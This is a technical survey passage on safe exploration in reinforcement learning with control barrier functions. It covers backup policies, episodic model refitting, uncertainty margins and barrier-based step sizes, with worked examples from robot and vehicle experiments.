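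Large margins on the backup can also cut exploration short in every episode. Suppose the prior's actual cost is 2 per episode and the budget is 5, but the penalty for uncertainty about the prior's path is 3.5. SOOPER then switches to the prior at the first step of every episode. This stall tends to resolve itself, because the prior's own runs reduce uncertainty along its path. The agent then has to try an unfamiliar action, and the remaining budget limits how uncertain that action can be. If 2 units of budget remain and λ = 10, the action may have a σ of up to 0.2. An agent can work up to a more unusual action through a series of similar ones, as the car did by closing the gap in small steps. With λ = 22,000, the largest permitted σ is about 0.00009, and the agent can hardly try anything new.

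Wendl and colleagues also removed the early endings from the simulation in the cart-pole and race-car tasks, so the learned policy got no signal that it was relying on the backup. The agent kept running up high costs and never reached the best safe performance. With the early endings, it called the backup less and less often as training went on. In the cart-pole task, when the bonus for uncertainty was too small, the agent explored too little and failed to expand its safe region.

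The prior can limit how far the agent goes, and more data can't remove that limit. Suppose the budget is 5 and the best policy drives through a narrow gap at a total cost of 4, half of it before the middle of the gap and half after. The prior is so cautious that, from the middle, it backs out and takes a long way round at a cost of 4. Switching to the prior there would bring the total to 6, so SOOPER switches before the car reaches the middle. This happens even if the agent knows the dynamics perfectly.

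The regret theorem excludes such cases by assuming that, from any state, the prior's cost is no higher than the best policy's. Wendl and colleagues state that without this assumption, SOOPER converges to the best policy it can reach safely with the given prior. SafeOpt has a similar limit, but it depends on a smoothness assumption rather than on how well the prior recovers from dangerous states. SOOPER updates its estimate of the prior's cost but never changes the prior. GoSafeOpt adds a new backup for every safe run, but each covers only states close to those the robot visited.

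## Does collecting data in episodes break the deadlock?

A designer who has no trusted backup can split learning into episodes, such as single drives or single walks, and change the controller only between them. The loop has four steps:

1. Run the current controller behind the current safety filter, and record the states, the inputs and h.
2. Compute the model error Δ, the measured dh/dt minus the predicted one, from the record.
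3. Fit a model to Δ.
4. Build a new filter with this model and start the next episode.

Collecting data in episodes leaves time to refit a Gaussian process or a neural network, which can take much longer than one control step. It also supplies data in large batches, which average out noise, and lets the designer perturb the inputs. But the margin stays fixed during each episode, and every batch comes from the region that the previous filter allowed.

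### What a frozen filter costs

In the earlier input-stall example, h drifts down from 1 at 0.1 per second, while the agent knows its gain too poorly to be sure that any push would help. Suppose the designer adds a tiny perturbation to the input, alternating between 0.034 and −0.034, and the agent takes 100 readings per second. After one second, the readings can make the gain estimate just precise enough for the agent to be sure that a strong push would help.

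If the agent refits its model after five seconds, h is 0.5 and a push of about 0.3 is certain to hold it steady. If the episode lasts twelve seconds, the filter becomes infeasible before the refit. The data collected by then are enough to certify a push of about 0.22, but the filter still uses the old model, so the system leaves the safe set. The event-triggered probing of Castañeda and colleagues avoids this delay by updating the model during the run.

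Updating only between episodes also slows expansion. In the row of four states with L = 0.5, an agent that updates after every reading can cross the row in one run. An agent that updates only between episodes certifies one more state at each update, so it first visits the fourth state in the fourth episode, however long the episodes are. With L = 0.6, a batch of readings at the second state helps, and with L = 0.7 neither schedule helps.

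Changing the controller between episodes can separate the effect of the input from the drift, which even a large batch from a controller that always applies the same input can't do. Suppose the model error at some state is b + au, where u is the input. An error of −0.1 at u = 2 fits b = −0.1 and a = 0 as well as it fits b = −0.5 and a = 0.2. If the next episode's controller applies u = 3 and the error is 0.1, only the second pair fits. But if each reading has a measurement error of 0.1, the estimate of a is off by about 0.14 when the two inputs differ by 1 and by about 1.4 when they differ by 0.1, so once the controller changes little between episodes, new episodes reveal almost nothing more about a.

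### A Segway with no margin

*Episodic Learning with Control Lyapunov Functions for Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019) applied the episodic loop to stability, in simulation. Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019) extended it to safety in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*. They fit a(x) and b(x) with neural networks, using data from all earlier episodes. They subtract no uncertainty margin, so no margin can block the agent, but the filter's safety then depends on how accurate the latest fit is.

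Because the first fits may be poor, the algorithm mixes the old and new controllers:

input = (1 − w) × (input from the nominal filter) + w × (input from the learned filter)

The applied input is a weighted average of the nominal and learned filters' inputs, and the trust weight w on the learned filter rises from episode to episode. Since dh/dt is linear in the input, its true value is the same weighted average of the rates the two inputs would produce. Suppose that in some state h may fall by at most 2 per second, and that it would fall by 4 per second under the nominal filter's input and by 2 under the learned filter's. With w = 0.5, h falls by 3 per second, which exceeds the limit. A low trust weight therefore protects against a bad fit but keeps part of the nominal model's error.

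Taylor and colleagues simulated a Segway whose mass and electrical parameters differed by up to 15% from those in the controller's nominal model. There was no reward to maximise. A hand-tuned controller kept the machine balanced, and the filter had to keep its tilt and tilt rate within limits. With the nominal model, h dropped below zero twice. After ten episodes from different starting conditions, the learned filter kept h above zero.

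On a real Segway, the barrier limited only the tilt rate while the machine followed a set speed profile. To collect data, the researchers ran this profile three times with the nominal filter, already knowing that it led to a violation. After they trained the networks once and set w to 1, h stayed above zero. The first episodes therefore put the physical machine at risk. The test involved only one refit, so it shows that a batch of data can correct a filter but not what happens over repeated rounds.

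*A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety* (2020) adds a bound on how far the remaining error can push the system outside the safe set. If the error lowers dh/dt by at most δ and α(h) = ah, a system that starts in the safe set keeps h at or above −δ/a. With a = 0.5, h can fall to −2 when δ = 1, but only to −0.4 when δ = 0.2. On the Segway, learning reduced the worst error along the test run, and h stayed within the bound both with and without learning. The researchers computed the error after the run, so the bound applies to a path the Segway had already taken.

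### A biped that has to survive long enough to learn

*Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* (Choi, Castañeda and colleagues, 2020) also leaves out the margin. Its simulated two-legged robot walks across randomly spaced stepping stones, with every part twice as heavy as the nominal model assumes. Two barriers keep the swinging foot on course for the next stone. The learning agent outputs corrections to the filter's constraints rather than choosing the steps. Its reward increases with how accurately those corrections predict the measured rates of change, and it is penalized for failures such as bad poses.

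Each episode lasted ten steps, and the final agent came from episode 133, after about 75 minutes of computing. In the evaluation, the trained robot placed its foot on all 20 stones and kept within its friction limit. The nominal filter missed a stone after 5.6 steps on average. Failures during training carried a penalty but damaged nothing, because the robot was simulated.

The method depends on the nominal controller lasting long enough to produce data. When the true masses were 0.7 times their nominal values, that controller failed after one walking step, but the agent still learned to walk safely. When they were 0.5 times nominal, the controller failed after 0.06 seconds (six time steps), and training did not succeed. A more cautious filter might have kept the robot up for longer, but Choi and colleagues did not test one.

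They also loaded the robot's torso with weights it had not trained with. On a robot with otherwise correct masses, the learned filter respected all the constraints for loads between 43 and 72 kilograms, or 134% to 225% of the robot's own weight. The lower limit probably exists because the agent had learned to correct for a heavy body and overcorrected for a lighter one, even though a lighter load is a smaller disturbance. The filter did not estimate uncertainty, so it could not detect the mismatch.

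### A margin that changes once per episode

Cheng and colleagues do keep a margin. Their filter runs at every time step, but they update the Gaussian process (GP) and the learning policy only between episodes. In the first episode, the GP has no data, so safety depends on the nominal model and the widest margin. Both of their tests were simulations.

In one experiment, a pendulum had to stay within 1 radian of upright, while the nominal model overstated its mass and length by 40%. In the other, the agent controlled the fourth of five cars in a row and was rewarded for saving fuel, but had to keep a gap of at least 2 metres. Both experiments combined the filter with two standard learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG. With the filter, neither system left its safe set in any episode, whereas almost all the car-following trials without it ended in collisions, even late in training.

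Cheng and colleagues' learning curves, plotted by episode, show that the filter also helped with the reward. Both filtered algorithms quickly came close to the best pendulum controller, and filtered TRPO learned the car task faster than TRPO alone. DDPG never found a good policy for the car, but its filtered version stayed safe.

These tasks are unlikely to reveal a deadlock at the boundary, because the filter keeps the agent out of states it has no reason to enter. The pendulum's best position is upright, as far from the limits as possible. The car's reward penalises gaps below 3 metres, which encourages the agent to stay a metre away from the barrier. A task that rewarded the agent more near the boundary would be a harder test.

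In such a test, the margin near the edge could grow back as the policy improves. To save computation, the GP uses only the latest batch of about 1,000 points. A better policy keeps the pendulum near upright, so that batch contains little data from anywhere else.

The pendulum, like the drone of Wang and colleagues, also breaks the assumption that the model error depends only on the state. Torque changes the pendulum's speed in proportion to 3/(ml²), where m is the mass and l the length. This factor is 3 in the real system and 1.09 in the nominal model, so the real pendulum responds about 2.7 times as strongly as the filter's model predicts. The GP can treat this difference as a function of the state only while the policy applies similar torques in a given state. When the policy changes between episodes, the old correction may be wrong, and the GP's margin does not cover this error. The runs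 still stayed safe.

To make learning more efficient, Cheng and colleagues train a second network on the filter's past corrections and add its output to the policy's proposals. By the end of training, the filter no longer had to make corrections on the pendulum. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) argues that the learning algorithm's loss function still does not explicitly account for the changes made by the filter and the second network. The agent may then misjudge the effects of its proposals.

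### Learning about a state without going there

An agent can learn some things about unvisited states from a model. *Safe exploration in model-based reinforcement learning using control barrier functions* (Cohen and Belta, 2023) does this during a single run, without episodes. Its agent learns a value function, which gives the lowest total cost achievable from each state. The usual learning signal is the Bellman error, the amount by which the current estimates violate the equation that the optimal value function and policy satisfy. The agent computes this error at its actual state and, using its learned model of the dynamics, at nearby points it has not visited. It can leave out the safety controller at these simulated points because no machine moves.

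On the real system, safety comes from a push that grows without limit near the boundary. The controller adds

−c g(x)ᵀ∇B(x)ᵀ, with B(x) = (1/h(x) − 1/h(0))²

to the learned input, where c is a positive constant and ∇B is the gradient of B. For a single state x with g = 1 and a limit at x = 1, so that h = 1 − x, the size of the push is 2cx/(1 − x)³. With c = 1, it is 8 at x = 0.5 and 1,800 at x = 0.9. With c = 0.001, it is only 0.008 at 0.5 and 1.8 at 0.9, but almost 2,000 at 0.99.

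This controller needs no estimate of the drift f, and therefore no margin for errors in it. It does need to know g, so an agent that is unsure which way its brakes act can't use it. It also needs actuators strong enough for the push, and Cohen and Belta acknowledge that a small c can demand inputs beyond a machine's physical limits.

They assume that f is a weighted sum of known functions, with unknown weights and a bounded leftover error. The weights the agent learns in one place then apply in another, provided the list of functions is right. For example, the car's rolling resistance is 0.2 + 10v + 0.5v². If the list contains a constant, v and v², exact measurements at three speeds around 12 metres per second determine the resistance at 24. If the list leaves out v², a line through the values at 10 and 14 metres per second predicts 458 newtons at 24, when the true figure is 528. More simulated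 points would repeat this error.

Simulated experience can end a stall in learning the value function, because the agent can estimate a state's value without visiting it. The data for learning f must still come from the real trajectory. Wendl and colleagues' SOOPER also trains in a learned model, but it ends each simulated run where the backup would take over.

In the main simulation, the system had two state variables and three unknown weights, and the list of functions was exactly right. The safety controller kept the system inside both a convex and a non-convex safe set. Without it, the learned policy left the convex set several times. With the barrier in the cost function instead, the system left the convex set early on and only later settled into a safe policy. The safety proof does not depend on how well the agent learns, but the convergence proof relies on conditions that nobody can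 fully check beforehand.

### Learning the model before the first episode

*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) collects the data first. It trains a group of neural networks on one million recorded transitions, then freezes them and uses them in a barrier filter while a policy learns online. Each network predicts the drift, the effect of the input and the size of the random noise. *CAPSULE* trains these networks offline because earlier work had found that learning this kind of model online could make training unstable. It also uses the second network of Cheng and colleagues.

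The method assumes that the recorded data cover the states the agent will need, so it relies on someone else having visited them and survived. The margin may not protect the agent where coverage is thin, because it uses only the average of the networks' noise estimates and ignores disagreement between their predictions. Suppose three networks predict changes of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, each with a noise estimate of 0.05. Their predictions have a standard deviation of 0.24, which is a strong sign of missing data. With a multiplier of 2, the margin is only 0.1, whereas one that included the disagreement would be about 0.5.

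Worryingly, this margin may not grow in unfamiliar states, which makes an agent less likely to get stuck there. Where the margin does stop the agent, online data cannot help, because the model never changes after the offline phase.

The direction of the margin is also a problem. The filter subtracts the margin from every predicted state variable before computing h, which is cautious only if a larger value of each variable makes the system safer. The benchmark tasks limit speed, and with the natural barrier, the limit minus the speed, subtracting the margin makes the robot look slower and therefore safer. Unless the code handles the sign differently from the printed formula, the margin loosens the constraint. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by working out how much each variable's error could lower h.

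Narava and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots (Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah) for one million online steps with five random seeds. It had fewer violations than three algorithms that constrain expected cost, with comparable rewards, but it did not eliminate them. On HalfCheetah, where breaking the speed limit does not end the episode, all the methods had many violations. The figures come from ten evaluation episodes after each policy update, so they do not measure safety during exploration. The method also received the million offline transitions, while the other algorithms received only the online steps.

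*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) learns both the drift and the effect of the inputs. It sets the uncertainty margin in the safety constraint with adaptive conformal prediction, which widens the margin when recent predictions miss too often and narrows it when they rarely miss. Recent misses are evidence about places the robot has been, so relying on the margin elsewhere still requires some reason to expect similar errors there.

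In *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent learns the barrier from samples that a safety sensor has labelled safe or unsafe. The method therefore needs a source of unsafe samples, and its safety bound applies to the physical system only if the learned safe set lies inside the true one.

### Step sizes from the barrier

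The distance to the safety limit, rather than model uncertainty, can also determine how bold the next experiment is. Garg, Silvas and Willems (2025) use this idea in *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control* to tune the heat pump that cools an electric vehicle's cabin. The agent chooses one temperature setting, and the compressor's outlet pressure must stay below 21 bar. The reward combines efficiency with how well the system meets the cooling demand. Their Gaussian process predicts the reward, not the dynamics. It helps decide which settings are worth trying but is not used in the safety check.

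Each experiment takes at least three minutes because the system holds the setting for 120 seconds and the agent then averages the reward over 60 more. The agent starts from a known safe setting of 15 °C and tries half a degree either way to find which direction brings the pressure closer to its limit. It then picks the setting with the most uncertain reward among those that could plausibly be the best. If that setting lies beyond the range already tried, the agent moves there in steps inversely proportional to a barrier value that grows as the pressure nears the limit.

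The printed parameter values must be wrong, because they give a barrier value that never exceeds 1.7, while the stopping rule requires 170. If two of the values are swapped, the formula gives about 190 at 1 bar from the limit, which is close to the stated figure. Each step is then roughly 0.15 °C per bar remaining, which is safe if the pressure rises by less than about 6.7 bar per degree. The method therefore relies on a Lipschitz constant, set implicitly by a tuning parameter, and Garg and colleagues warn that too large a value of this parameter can lead to violations. They also assume that the pressure changes in only one direction as the setting rises.

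With this rule, the agent can approach the limit without knowing the dynamics, but it slows down as it gets closer. If the pressure rises by 1 bar per degree, each step uses about 15% of the remaining room. Reducing the room from 6 bar to 1 bar takes about twelve steps, or at least 36 minutes.

In simulation, the method satisfied the pressure limit and came within 1.25% of the best setting. It needed 28% less experiment time than random exploration and 18% less than exploration guided by uncertainty alone. On a vehicle test bench, it again satisfied the limit and reached an efficiency within 2% of the true optimum. This is good evidence that the method can tune one setting in steady conditions, but its three-minute wait between measurements is too long for a car that must brake while its speed and gap are changing.

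### Choosing the next episode

The perturbation can be smaller when the episode will provide more readings. In the gain example, 10,000 readings with a perturbation of 0.0034 would be as informative as 100 with a perturbation of 0.034, if their errors are independent. Long episodes can therefore use perturbations that hardly affect the reward.

It also matters whether the perturbation is added before or after the filter. Choi and colleagues add random noise after the filter, so the noise is never checked, which is acceptable for a simulated robot that may fall. In Cheng and colleagues' algorithm, the randomness comes from the policy, and the filter corrects the result. Filtering last is safer, but the filter can clip the perturbation. In the gain example, the filter leaves more room for positive inputs than for negative ones, so a designer who wants large perturbations should make them positive.

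Besides making small perturbations, the agent can plan a whole trajectory through uncertain states that the current filter allows. ActSafe's rule of picking the policy with the highest total uncertainty along its path can mislead, because the model is not updated during the episode. Suppose one trajectory takes ten readings at one point and another takes one reading at each of ten unrelated points. With a standard deviation of 1 everywhere, both have a total uncertainty of 10. But with measurement noise of 0.3, the first has an information gain of 2.4 and the second 12.5.

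An agent that updates its model after each reading can move on once the first point is no longer uncertain. A planner that works in episodes has to predict this drop in uncertainty. Before the machine moves, a planner with a GP can compute the margin that an episode would leave, because the standard deviation does not depend on the measured values.

The same calculation helps in deciding when to stop. Garg and colleagues stop when no promising setting remains, when the best setting has changed by less than 0.01 °C for five experiments, when the pressure comes within about 1 bar of its limit, or after 50 experiments. A stalled search can meet the second condition as easily as a finished one, because the best setting stops changing in both cases.

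A planner with a GP can check whether another episode could certify anything new. Suppose a state just outside the certified set has a predicted surplus of 0.5 in the barrier condition, a standard deviation of 0.5 and β = 2. Its margin of 1.0 exceeds the surplus, so the state is not certified. If its correlation with the nearest permitted point is 0.9, enough readings at that point can lower the margin to 0.44, which is below the surplus, so another episode is worthwhile. If the correlation is 0.8, the margin never falls below 0.6, however many readings the agent takes. Further episodes would then not certify the state unless the readings raised the predicted surplus or other permitted points added information.
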